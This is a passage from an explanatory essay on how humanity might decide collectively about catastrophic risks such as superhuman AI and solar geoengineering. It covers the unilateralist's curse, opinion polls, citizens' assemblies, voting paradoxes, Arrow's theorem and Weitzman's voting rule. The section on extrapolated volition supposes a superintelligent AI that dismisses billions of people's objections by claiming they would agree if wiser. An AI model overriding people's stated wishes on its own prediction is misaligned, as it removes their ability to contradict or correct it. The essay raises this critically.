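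Existing laws and customs sometimes provide a suitable rule. National laws help less with a worldwide danger, because the action can go ahead in whichever country views it most favourably. People can also create a new procedure. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. If no vote is possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent imagine one and act only if a majority would approve. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so this works less well than a real vote, but it should restrain optimists who know they are optimists.

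Who should vote is less clear. The people able to act are often easy to identify, but they may be a biased sample, since people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. A vote among the heads of companies building superhuman AI, for example, would leave out everyone who thought the project too dangerous to join. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a case where two of the three people able to act favour doing so, but nearly all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They think it might be morally better to let those millions vote, but leave the matter open.

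It is hard to widen the vote on whether to release a secret, because outsiders can't judge the secret without learning it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest, in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that the experts could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the facts. This might work if the experts were honest with themselves, but outsiders would have no way to check.

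### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues take seriously the objection that many people who defied their contemporaries turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. In the 2013 version, they also consider Galileo, and admit that it is embarrassing for the principle to imply that he should have obeyed the Church.

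They reply that we may remember successes better than failures, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. They also argue that past societies punished dissent so heavily that the curse may have helped by offsetting the pressure to conform. If that pressure has weakened, as they think it has in science, the curse could do more harm now than it did in Galileo's time. The earlier version adds that humanity may have been lucky. Centuries of scientific risk-taking may amount to one large bet on science, so even a long run of successes doesn't prove that the bet was wise.

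*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another blog post, argues that groups still put pressure on people to conform. They deny dissenters funding and promotion, sue them or imprison them. Improving on accepted ideas is already hard, so the post argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress, and that people who oppose an action should point to its specific dangers. This is a good argument about most scientific research, but it is weaker for existential risk, because the historical record can't include a case in which one person's mistake ended humanity.

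Stanislav Petrov, one of the post's heroes, also fits the argument badly. In 1983, Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and he may have helped prevent a launch. His example is a better reason to let more people stop a nuclear strike than to let more people start one.

Conformity can also help a group act against the public interest. The 2013 version gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. The public is better off if each boss acts on his own judgement. Likewise, a small group of governments or companies might use the principle to keep its members cooperating against everyone else's interests.

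Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks society often has the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, because that testing exists to catch dangerous drugs. Investors and customers similarly sort through the ideas of overconfident entrepreneurs. He argues that the curse matters more for unlikely but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he thought future AI would combine all three.

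### Shared goals and honest mistakes

In the model, it makes no difference who acts, which is often untrue of AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "savior's trap", in which a developer believes that its rivals are less careful and rushes to build the technology before they do. Such a developer might agree that the technology is dangerous and still think it better to go first. But it should discount its confidence in its own carefulness, because if five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong.

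The model also assumes that everyone has the same goal, so people disagree only because they misjudge the action's true value. That could describe Maria and Tom, but Maria and Ines disagree only about whether the gamble is worth taking, so averaging their answers wouldn't bring either of them closer to the truth.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason not to let the most optimistic person decide alone, even when everyone has the same goal. Many procedures would prevent that. All of humanity could vote, but a vote among five well-informed experts might work just as well. Either vote could protect a farmer in Kenya from one overconfident astronomer, but the farmer would have a say only in the world vote.

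## Finding out what people want

A world vote on superhuman AI or on cooling the planet is unlikely any time soon, but there are other ways to find out what people want. Pollsters can survey them, organisers can bring a randomly selected group together to discuss the question, or theorists can try to work out what people would want if they knew more. These methods draw on different information and can give different answers.

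| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | First answers from hundreds or thousands of people | The share who choose each answer |
| Deliberation | The views of a small random group after briefings and discussion | Recommendations |
| Extrapolation | People's present wishes, and a theory of how knowledge and reflection would change them | A prediction of what they would want |

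Baum calls this step measurement, and thinks it is hard because people don't have a single, consistent set of values to measure. He cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found rates from −6 per cent a year to infinity. At the lowest rate, a harm in 100 years would matter nearly 500 times as much as the same harm today, and at the highest it wouldn't matter at all. Some of the variation depends on whether researchers asked about money or health, but much of it seems to come from their methods.

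### How bad would extinction be?

Parfit devised a thought experiment to separate two reasons for fearing extinction, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned it into a survey in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most put them in that order. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first difference, which is four times as large, while someone who cares most about humanity's future should choose the second, because only extinction ends that future.

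Parfit thought the second difference was greater but expected most people to disagree, and they did. The researchers also tried four other versions of the question. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that survivors could recover and go on to a long future. In the fourth, they told participants that humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it went extinct. The table gives the share who thought the second difference was greater, in samples of 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students.

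| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Promise of a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims and neglect the long term unless someone mentions it. They suggest that people's answers to the basic question may not be their considered views, partly because participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to choose the second difference. But the researchers reminded participants only that the future could be long, not that it could be miserable, and the last version of the question assumed a wonderful future. A pollster in Britain could have reported that 23, 50 or 77 per cent chose the second difference, depending on how much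 the pollster told people about the future.

The researchers also asked the same basic question of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 chose the second difference. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the people who work hardest to prevent extinction have unusual reasons for doing so, and that asking them would be a poor substitute for asking everyone else.

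Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that the priority people give to preventing extinction also depends on how they are asked. In a sample of 185 Americans, 63 per cent agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, they put it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Unlike the second group, the first could call it the top priority without having to place it above other issues.

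Unlike most pollsters, Coleman and colleagues also asked separately for a judgement (the chance of extinction within 100 years) and for something closer to a preference (how high that chance would have to be before preventing extinction became the top priority). The median American answers were 5 per cent and 30 per cent. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

The second number isn't stable, so a government that treated this threshold as the public's limit on acceptable risk would be relying on a figure that can change greatly with one extra question. In a separate experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for everyone else. Yet the two groups gave extinction about the same priority relative to other problems,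 and a short course in calculating expected value didn't change priorities either.

### Polls on AI and on cooling the planet

American opinion on AI is fairly consistent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent said too slowly. Most Democrats (76 per cent) and most Republicans (54 per cent) said too quickly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five surveys with different questions and finds more negative than positive views in each.

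The wording still affected the size of the gap. The Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 per cent said harm and 34 per cent said good. Among people who took a side, 15 per cent were positive in the Pew survey and 38 per cent in the Quinnipiac survey.

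A later Quinnipiac poll addressed extinction more directly and found that 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But a person can be very concerned and still want to go ahead, as Maria did at a 5 per cent risk. Few pollsters state the odds and the possible benefits, which they would have to do to find out who would accept the risk.

Opinion is more mixed outside the United States. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and found almost as many people excited by AI as nervous about it, and often people were both. People in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. Trust may explain part of this divide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that people in Southeast Asia were the most optimistic about AI and the most confident that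 their governments could regulate it. If they expect good regulation, they may think the risk is smaller, in which case they disagree with Europeans about the facts as well as about what they want.

Two polls published within a week of each other in September 2026 show how much the results depend on the question asked. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality in a Pew survey that also covered 37 countries. A company that wanted to claim the world's support would probably cite Gallup, but both polls can be right, since a woman may expect AI to make her own life easier and put her neighbour out of work.

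Global results also depend on how pollsters combine countries. Ipsos normally averages its national results without adjusting for population, so its figures, like votes in the UN General Assembly, give too much weight to people in small countries. If 80 per cent of Indians and 40 per cent of Hungarians were excited about AI, the average of the two countries would be 60 per cent, but the share of their combined population would be almost 80 per cent. Surveys of 32 or 37 countries leave out most of the world's states, and online surveys miss people without internet access, so a poor farmer in Kenya is less likely to be sampled than an office worker in Nairobi.

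People are much less familiar with technologies for cooling the planet than with AI. Chad Baum, Livia Fritz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries about solar geoengineering and ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air, in *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies across the Global North and Global South*. People in the global South were more supportive, but also more worried that solar geoengineering would divide the risks unfairly between rich and poor countries. The researchers linked the greater support to people there being younger and feeling more threatened by climate change. A survey of only Europe and North America would have missed these differences.

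When people know little about a technology, their answers partly depend on how the pollster describes it. Someone might support spraying reflective particles to cool the planet until she learned that it could warm very quickly if the spraying suddenly stopped. First impressions help predict how the public would react to a proposal, but they are weak evidence that people have accepted its dangers.

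### Asking people after they have talked

Citizens' assemblies are meant to solve this problem by having randomly chosen people hear from experts and discuss what they hear. In 2021 the Global Assembly tried this worldwide, asking how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively.

The organisers picked 100 places by a lottery that gave densely populated areas a higher chance. Local organisations recruited several candidates near each place, and a second lottery selected 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and region. The members met online, with interpreters, for 68 hours between October and December. They presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, though no government had promised to act on it. The declaration called, among other things, for the law to treat severe environmental destruction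 as a crime.

The assembly had one member for every 79 million people, so most countries had no member. Even a perfectly random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so an assembly of this size can't measure precisely how many people hold a view. Its advantage is that the members can learn from the evidence and from one another. Maria and Tom, for instance, might come to agree on the chance of extinction.

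After 68 hours of discussion, though, the members are no longer typical of the public, most of whom have heard none of the evidence. Supporters reply that an assembly is meant to show what the public would think if it had the same opportunity. Whoever writes the briefing therefore has a lot of influence. In the extinction survey, a reminder a few sentences long doubled the share of people who gave priority to the long term. An assembly on superhuman AI might well reach one conclusion after a briefing on curing diseases and another after a briefing on extinction. Letting opposing experts check the material helps, but somebody still has to choose the experts.

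In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want to extend deliberation to everyone and create an open record of the "will of humanity". They define a person's will as her considered preferences about all possible futures, which determine how she would voluntarily act. The will of humanity is a matrix of everyone's wills, with one row for each person. They think anything that affects all of humanity, such as the United Nations or a superintelligent AI, should probably follow the will of humanity.

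A tiny version for the earlier vote would contain the utilities of the three voters:

| | Technology works | Present world | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Tom | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Ines | 100 | 98 | 0 |

The full matrix would have 8.3 billion rows and would have to cover every possible future, so most of its entries would be estimates. Even a complete matrix wouldn't settle the vote. Maria and Tom have identical rows but vote differently because they disagree about the chance of extinction, which isn't in the matrix. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that turning the matrix into a decision requires an aggregation rule, but they don't say which rule is right. Their proposal would improve on opinion polls if it worked, but someone else would still have to make two of the hardest choices, which estimate of extinction risk to use and how to combine people's preferences.

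### What people would want if they knew more

People can want something only because they are mistaken. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred may choose one of two boxes, and he asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this, and knew that Fred only wanted the diamond, would give him box B.

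Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act on these predicted wishes where they agreed and mostly hold back where they conflicted. He also thought it should need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about.

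Even if Maria and Tom came to agree that the gamble was worth taking, Ines might still object after more thought. The AI would then presumably hold back, preserving the present world, as she wanted. Acting only on agreement therefore favours people who like things as they are, which may be the right bias when the gamble risks extinction.

As Baum objects, the designers would still have to choose whom to include and how to combine those people's views. Yudkowsky would include "humankind", but it is still unclear what to do about children, future people and mass murderers. He also suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. That weighting may be sensible, but another designer could choose different numbers and get a different result.

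The designers must also decide how people would do this hypothetical thinking and when it should stop. Yudkowsky wanted people to develop together because he expected social contact to make them nicer. Baum replies that groups tend to conform and favour their own members, and that philosophers who worked largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy.

These choices would matter less if everyone reached the same conclusions whichever way they reflected. Baum accepts that aggregation is irrelevant when people agree, but nobody knows whether they would agree. The survey evidence that careful reasoners are more concerned about losing humanity's future is slightly encouraging. But Baum doubts that Benatar wanted humanity to die out before he took up moral philosophy, and sees this as a case where reflection made someone's values worse.

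Nobody could check the AI's prediction, either. Suppose it predicted that humanity, on reflection, would accept a 20 per cent chance of extinction in return for a wonderful future. People can contradict a pollster who misreports their answers, but if billions of people objected to this prediction, the AI could reply that they would change their minds if they were wiser.

### Should every preference count?

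Some preferences, such as wanting humanity to go extinct, look like obvious candidates for exclusion. About 7 per cent of Americans in two of Coleman and colleagues' samples, and 9 per cent of the Chinese sample, said it would be good if humanity went extinct within the next 100 years. Around two-thirds of each sample said it would be bad, and the rest said neither.

The true share of people who favour extinction may be smaller than the 7 per cent Coleman and colleagues found. Roser warns against surveys whose participants sign themselves up, and cites one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3 per cent agreed. Coleman and colleagues also recruited through online platforms that people join voluntarily. They removed many participants who failed attention checks, but a few careless or joking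 answers could still account for much of their result. Still, some people sincerely believe that extinction would be good.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi argued that society should aim to satisfy people's preferences, except those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. His theory rests on goodwill towards everyone, but he didn't think goodwill towards sadists required anyone to help them hurt people. Their other wishes, such as for food or company, would still count.

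Goodin discussed a broader version of this idea in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He distinguished rules that restrict the result of a collective decision, such as a constitutional ban on torture, from rules that remove some preferences before anyone counts them, which he called laundering. One argument for laundering is that people disown some of their own preferences, as a smoker does when she wishes she didn't want cigarettes. Public debate can also make people launder their own preferences, because few will openly give spite as their reason for supporting a proposal.

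Two people might vote for extinction for different reasons. One hates humanity and wants everyone to suffer. Harsanyi would exclude his preference, and he might not want to defend it in public. The other agrees with Benatar that being born is always a harm, and wants to spare future people from it. She bears no malice, endorses her view after thinking hard about it, and is happy to argue for it, as Benatar did in a book. Neither Harsanyi's test nor Goodin's gives a good reason to exclude her.

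Harsanyi later proposed leaving out all preferences about how other people's lives should go, even kind ones. That would exclude her preference, but also a grandfather's wish that his grandchildren outlive him and anyone's wish that humanity continue after their own death. Excluding her simply because extinction would be terrible would assume an answer to the question the vote is meant to settle.

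Restricting the result works better here. A rule against killing people who want to live would block most routes to extinction, however anyone voted. The Benatar supporter could accept it, because Benatar wants humanity to end by people no longer having children and doesn't think his argument justifies killing them. The rule wouldn't prevent a generation from choosing to have no children, but each person would be deciding for herself.

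Excluding the 7 per cent who favour extinction from a vote of all humanity would hardly matter, because the two-thirds on the other side would easily outvote them. They are more dangerous when one person can act alone. The unilateralist's curse concerns well-meaning people who make mistakes, but someone who wants extinction could act deliberately. Restricting such people's access to dangerous pathogens is therefore more useful than denying them a vote.

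Exclusion also gives dangerous power to whoever decides who is left out. Baum points out that ideas of madness have changed greatly over the centuries, so today's ideas about who is unfit to take part may be wrong too. A government could call its opponents antisocial to avoid counting their preferences.

### Changing society to change the answer

Baum's paper on manipulation covers every way of altering society's combined values to get a preferred result. Some are harmless or good, such as teaching ethics or winning an argument. Others are familiar from crooked elections. Designers can include only their allies, ask loaded questions or draw districts that favour one side. Outsiders can hack the system or influence it through ordinary use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and a vocal minority soon taught it to be obscene.

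A manipulator can also change the population instead of the procedure. Baum argues that this has already happened. Indigenous peoples tend to give more moral weight to future generations and to nature, and they would be a much larger share of humanity if colonisers had not killed so many of them. Even a fair poll of everyone now alive would therefore reflect past genocides, and might give future generations less weight as a result.

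In Baum's most alarming example, one country builds a superintelligent AI that will follow the combined values of everyone alive. Another country, which has spent its money on weapons, kills the first country's entire population so that the AI will follow the attackers' values instead. The attackers might also misjudge the consequences, since a large nuclear war could cause famine in their own country. A plan to give everyone a say could therefore create a motive for the kind of catastrophe it was supposed to prevent. He thinks states would rarely go that far, but they might be tempted to if a machine were about to settle the world's future.

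People can't rely on society's combined values to judge which manipulations are wrong, because a successful manipulation changes those values. If only living adults count, nothing in the procedure itself counts against killing some of them. Baum suggests limiting which decisions are based on the combined values, for example by designing an AI mainly to increase total welfare and letting it follow public opinion where this reduces welfare only slightly. That would reduce the incentive for manipulation, but only by giving the designers' ethical views more influence.

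A narrower remedy would be to fix the list of participants and record their preferences on a particular date. Killing opponents after that date would gain nothing, because their recorded preferences would still count. But manipulators would have a strong reason to act before the date, and people who changed their minds afterwards would be held to their old preferences.

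## Voting rules for an outcome everyone shares

Even with an honest and complete record of what every adult wanted, someone would still have to turn billions of answers into one policy. Majority rule can fail to settle the choice when there are three or more options, because whichever one the government chooses, most people may prefer a different one.

### A majority against every policy

Suppose the world could ban a dangerous new technology, license it to a few approved companies, or let anyone use it. Voters fall into three groups.

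| Group | Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | Ban | License | Permit |
| Moderate | 35% | License | Permit | Ban |
| All-or-nothing | 25% | Permit | Ban | License |

The all-or-nothing voters think licensing would make a few companies far too powerful. They want everyone to have the technology, but failing that they would rather nobody had it.

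The cautious and all-or-nothing voters, who together make up 65 per cent, prefer a ban to licensing. Of all voters, 75 per cent prefer licensing to permitting, and 60 per cent prefer permitting to a ban, so each option loses to another in a majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of majority cycle in 1785.

When preferences form a cycle, the order of the votes can decide the result. If a world assembly first votes between a ban and licensing, the ban wins and then loses to permitting. If it first votes between licensing and permitting, licensing wins and then loses to the ban. If it first votes between permitting and the ban, permitting wins and then loses to licensing. A chair who knows how people will vote can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order.

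Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, points out that a cycle in people's preferences doesn't mean a legislature will keep switching between options. In laboratory experiments, committees with such preferences often settle on one. But if the assembly settles on permitting and the technology kills everyone, the 75 per cent who preferred licensing won't get another chance to vote for it.

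Requiring an option to win more than two-thirds of the votes to beat another prevents cycles among three options. In this example, only the preference for licensing over permitting has enough votes. But MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, notes that the threshold has to rise with the number of options, to 1 − 1/N for N options. With ten options, an option would need more than 90 per cent of the votes to beat another, so few comparisons would produce a winner.

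The political scientist William Riker concluded that the phrase "will of the people" is often meaningless. If he is right, there may be no will of humanity for a vote to record. Ingham thinks majority cycles are a bigger problem for governments that claim to carry out the people's wishes than for referendums, because citizens who vote directly on a policy control the result whether or not they have a collective will.

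### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better than majority voting. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group, and set five conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have. Three people can rank three options in 2,197 combinations, counting ties.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
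- It satisfies the Pareto principle, so if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preference between two options always becomes the group's preference, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options. Majority voting breaks the second condition, as the cycle shows.

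The Borda count avoids cycles by giving points for each place in a voter's ranking, but it breaks the fourth condition. Suppose five officials decide on the technology, and an option earns 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second. Three officials rank the ban first, licensing second and permitting last. The other two put licensing first and the ban second. The ban wins by 8 points to 7. If those two officials move the ban to the bottom of their lists, licensing wins by 7 to 6, even though every official still ranks the ban and licensing in the same order relative to each other. This gives voters a reason to misstate their preferences.

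A dictator in Arrow's sense may have no real power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a committee of three who always copies the person sitting next to him. He is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator. Arrow's condition ruling out dictators is more convincing when people could have any preferences at all, because a dictator then gets his way even when everyone else disagrees. An astronomer with a transmitter isn't quite a dictator in this sense, because she can end the silence against everyone else's wishes but can't keep it if another astronomer transmits.

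One might relax the second condition by requiring consistency only when the group strictly prefers one option to another, not when it is indifferent. Allan Gibbard showed that this leads to an oligarchy, a set of people who can settle any question if they agree and who each have a veto. The oligarchy could include all of humanity, in which case one person's objection would prevent the group from preferring one option to another.

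### When preferences fit along a line

Arrow's first condition may be too strong, since some combinations of preferences rarely occur. The three policies run from strictest to loosest: ban, license, permit. A voter has single-peaked preferences if she has a favourite in this order and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The cautious voters' preferences peak at the ban, and the moderates' peak at licensing. The all-or-nothing voters like licensing least, so their preferences are not single-peaked.

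In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of people cannot produce a cycle if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. If the all-or-nothing voters ranked licensing second instead of last, licensing would beat a ban by 60 per cent to 40 and permitting by 75 per cent to 25.

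No ordering of the options makes every group's preferences single-peaked, as Morreau (2025) invites readers to check in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last. In this example each option is some group's last choice, so whichever option is in the middle, one group ranks it last.

The all-or-nothing group can also be very small. If the cautious and moderate groups each had 49 per cent of the votes and the all-or-nothing group had 2 per cent, a ban would beat licensing by 51 to 49, licensing would beat permitting by 98 to 2, and permitting would beat a ban by 51 to 49. Such voters can also be reasonable. In Ingham's example, they want their country either to escalate a war or to get out of it, and think that continuing at the present level is the worst choice.

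According to the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago, virtually every real election has a candidate who would beat each of the others, largely because voters line up from left to right. Feld and Grofman, in *Partial single-peakedness*, say there is practically no political situation in which everyone's preferences over all the options are single-peaked. Both claims can be true, because a few exceptions usually don't matter when one side has a clear majority.

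Elections may be a poor guide to complicated policies, though. Suppose a treaty on AI has to settle both how strict the safety tests are and how countries share the profits. Ingham explains that when options differ in two or more ways, there is almost never one that beats all the others, even if everyone has an ideal treaty and likes compromises. A country that cares mainly about safety can concede some of the profits to one that cares mainly about money, and the two can join others to outvote whatever treaty is proposed. Another coalition can then outvote their treaty in the same way.

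The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to fitting on a single line, but Ingham finds no solid evidence for this. If discussion does help, members of a citizens' assembly could avoid a voting cycle by agreeing on what they were choosing between, even if they disagreed on which policy to choose.

### The country that wants the most cooling

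How much to cool the planet is closer to a choice along a single scale. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year for spraying enough reflective particles to offset the warming projected for this century. A medium-sized economy could pay for that by itself. Emissions cuts are so expensive that countries are tempted to be free riders, who leave the work to others. With cooling this cheap, the danger is instead a free driver, the party that wants the most cooling and so sets the level for everyone. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this can happen even if no one makes a mistake.

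In Weitzman's model, each party has a preferred level of cooling. The party loses φ, a number between 0 and 1, for each unit above that level and 1 − φ for each unit below it. If too much cooling is worse than too little, φ is more than a half. Weitzman wants the level with the smallest total loss across all parties.

Let F be the share of parties that already have as much cooling as they want, or more. A small increase costs each of them φ per unit and saves each of the others 1 − φ. The average change in loss is:

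φF − (1 − φ)(1 − F) = F − (1 − φ)

This is negative when F is less than 1 − φ, so more cooling reduces the total loss until F reaches 1 − φ and increases it after that. The best level is therefore where a share 1 − φ of the parties want less cooling and a share φ want more.

A vote can find this level without anyone calculating the losses. Parties that want more cooling vote for an increase, which the assembly should approve only if at least a share φ vote for it. A reduction needs a share of at least 1 − φ. Weitzman proves that the level with the smallest total loss is the one that no proposal can defeat under this rule. When φ is one half, the rule is ordinary majority voting and the median party decides.

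For example, suppose five parties of equal size want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of cooling, and φ is 0.7.

| Level of cooling | Parties that want more | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 (median) | 2 of 5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 (free driver) | None | 7.0 |

An increase from 0 to 1 passes with 80 per cent support. An increase from 1 to 2 gets only 60 per cent and fails, so the level stays at 1, where the loss is smallest. If the free driver had already imposed 4, reductions would need only 30 per cent support and would bring the level back to 1. Even a complete ban, with a loss of 3.0, would be much better than letting the free driver choose.

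The rule also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. The party that wants 4 gains nothing by claiming to want 40, because it would still have one vote on each increase. If the assembly averaged everyone's answers instead, this lie would raise the level from 2 to 9.2.

Weitzman calls his assumptions very strong and admits that he can't firmly justify the most important one, that every party has the same φ and loses the same amount for each unit. Suppose the party that wants no cooling would lose its monsoon, so that its loss per unit is 5 instead of 0.7. The total loss from one unit would then be 6.8, and the best level would be 0. But that party would still have only one vote, and the assembly would still choose 1. The model also adds one party's losses to another's, a step that Harsanyi defended with a theorem about how groups should evaluate gambles.

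Steadily growing losses are a poor description of extinction. If a fourth unit of cooling could cause a global famine, it would do far more harm than the third. In practice, governments would also have to decide where to spray as well as how much, and with more than one choice to make, voting cycles could return.

### Who sets the threshold?

Weitzman proposes a three-quarters majority, which is right if overdoing the cooling is three times as bad as underdoing it. He calls the number somewhat arbitrary and says a more cautious person might prefer four-fifths and a less cautious one two-thirds. He thinks a constitutional convention would ideally choose the required majority well before anyone wanted to start spraying, when countries might not yet know which side they would be on.

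Many countries could already guess which threshold would suit them. In the example, any threshold above 80 per cent leads to no cooling, and any threshold between 40 and 60 per cent leads to 2 units. A low-lying country that expects to want a lot of cooling would argue for a low threshold, and a cold country would argue for a high one. The convention would also need a voting rule, so the dispute about how much to cool the planet could start there.

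Weitzman has no good answer to why countries would give up the power to act alone, and asks what the alternative is. He thinks a free-driver problem may be slightly easier to solve than a free-rider problem, because countries don't first have to agree on who pays. That advantage may be smaller for superhuman AI. Everyone would share an agreed limit on AI capabilities, as they would share the amount of cooling from geoengineering, but giving up more capable systems could cost a leading company a fortune.

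### Options a society can consent to

Weitzman's rule picks one level for everybody. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) consider which options a society could defensibly choose. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The procedure then removes the options that should not have society's consent, and someone else chooses among the rest later. It may remove every option or none. Dong and colleagues give three reasons for removing an option: too few people accept it, it treats a minority too badly, or a clearly better option is available.

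An approval threshold rules out options with weak support by requiring approval from, for example, half of the voters or 90 per cent of them. Dong and colleagues prove that a threshold is the only way to judge each option separately if the procedure treats all voters and options alike and extra approval never counts against an option. But a 50 per cent threshold would let through an option that 49 per cent find intolerable.

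To protect minorities, they propose the Disapproval Veto Core, which lets a group block an option if it meets two conditions. Nobody in the group finds the option acceptable, and the share of all the options that everyone in the group prefers to it is greater than:

1 − (size of the group ÷ number of voters)

Suppose 30 of 100 voters disapprove of the same two options out of ten and all rank them lowest. To block an option, the group must prefer more than 70 per cent of the options to it. All 30 voters prefer the other eight options to these two, so they can block both. They can't block the option third from the bottom, even if they all disapprove of it, because they prefer only seven options to it, exactly 70 per cent. A group of 31 voters with the same preferences could block that option too.

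The same rule resolves the cycle over the dangerous technology if each group finds its last choice unacceptable. Each group prefers two of the three options, or about 67 per cent, to its last choice. The cautious voters need more than 60 per cent to block permitting, and the moderates need more than 65 per cent to block a ban, so both can do so. The all-or-nothing voters need more than 75 per cent to block licensing, so they can't, and licensing is the only option left.

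The weakness of this rule is that a group's power depends on which options are on the list. Suppose 40 per cent of humanity think transmitting to a nearby star is unacceptable. To block transmission, they must prefer more than 60 per cent of the options to it. If the only options are to transmit now or never, they prefer only half, so they can't block it. If waiting 50 years is added as an option and they prefer that too, they prefer two-thirds of the options and can block transmission, even if nobody chooses to wait.

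The Disapproval Veto Core can also let through an option that hardly anyone accepts, because the people who reject it may not agree on what would be better. Dong and colleagues correct this by dividing the size of the group by the number of voters who approve of the option, rather than by the total number of voters. The 30 objectors could then block their bottom four options if the other 70 voters approved of them, and a majority could block anything it disapproved of.

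Dong and colleagues also want to exclude options that some people reject if there are others that everybody accepts. Among 8.3 billion people, there would probably be no option that everybody accepts. A related test compares options in pairs and removes those that do badly against the rest.

They tested these rules on five datasets, including political elections, priorities for kidney transplants and AI answers to ethical questions. Conflicts between the principles were common. In 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers, a simple majority threshold accepted an answer that a minority should have been able to block. In all nine political examples, the Disapproval Veto Core accepted options that fewer than half of the voters approved of. The corrected version avoided both faults throughout.

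None of these cases involved a danger to everybody. Dong and colleagues also assume that voters answer honestly, but a group that mildly disliked an option could call it unacceptable to block it. People would have a strong reason to do this if survival were at stake. Even the corrected rule lets society "consent" to an option that some people find unacceptable. If the 30 objectors believed that all ten options could kill them, they could still block only four.

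### A veto for everyone

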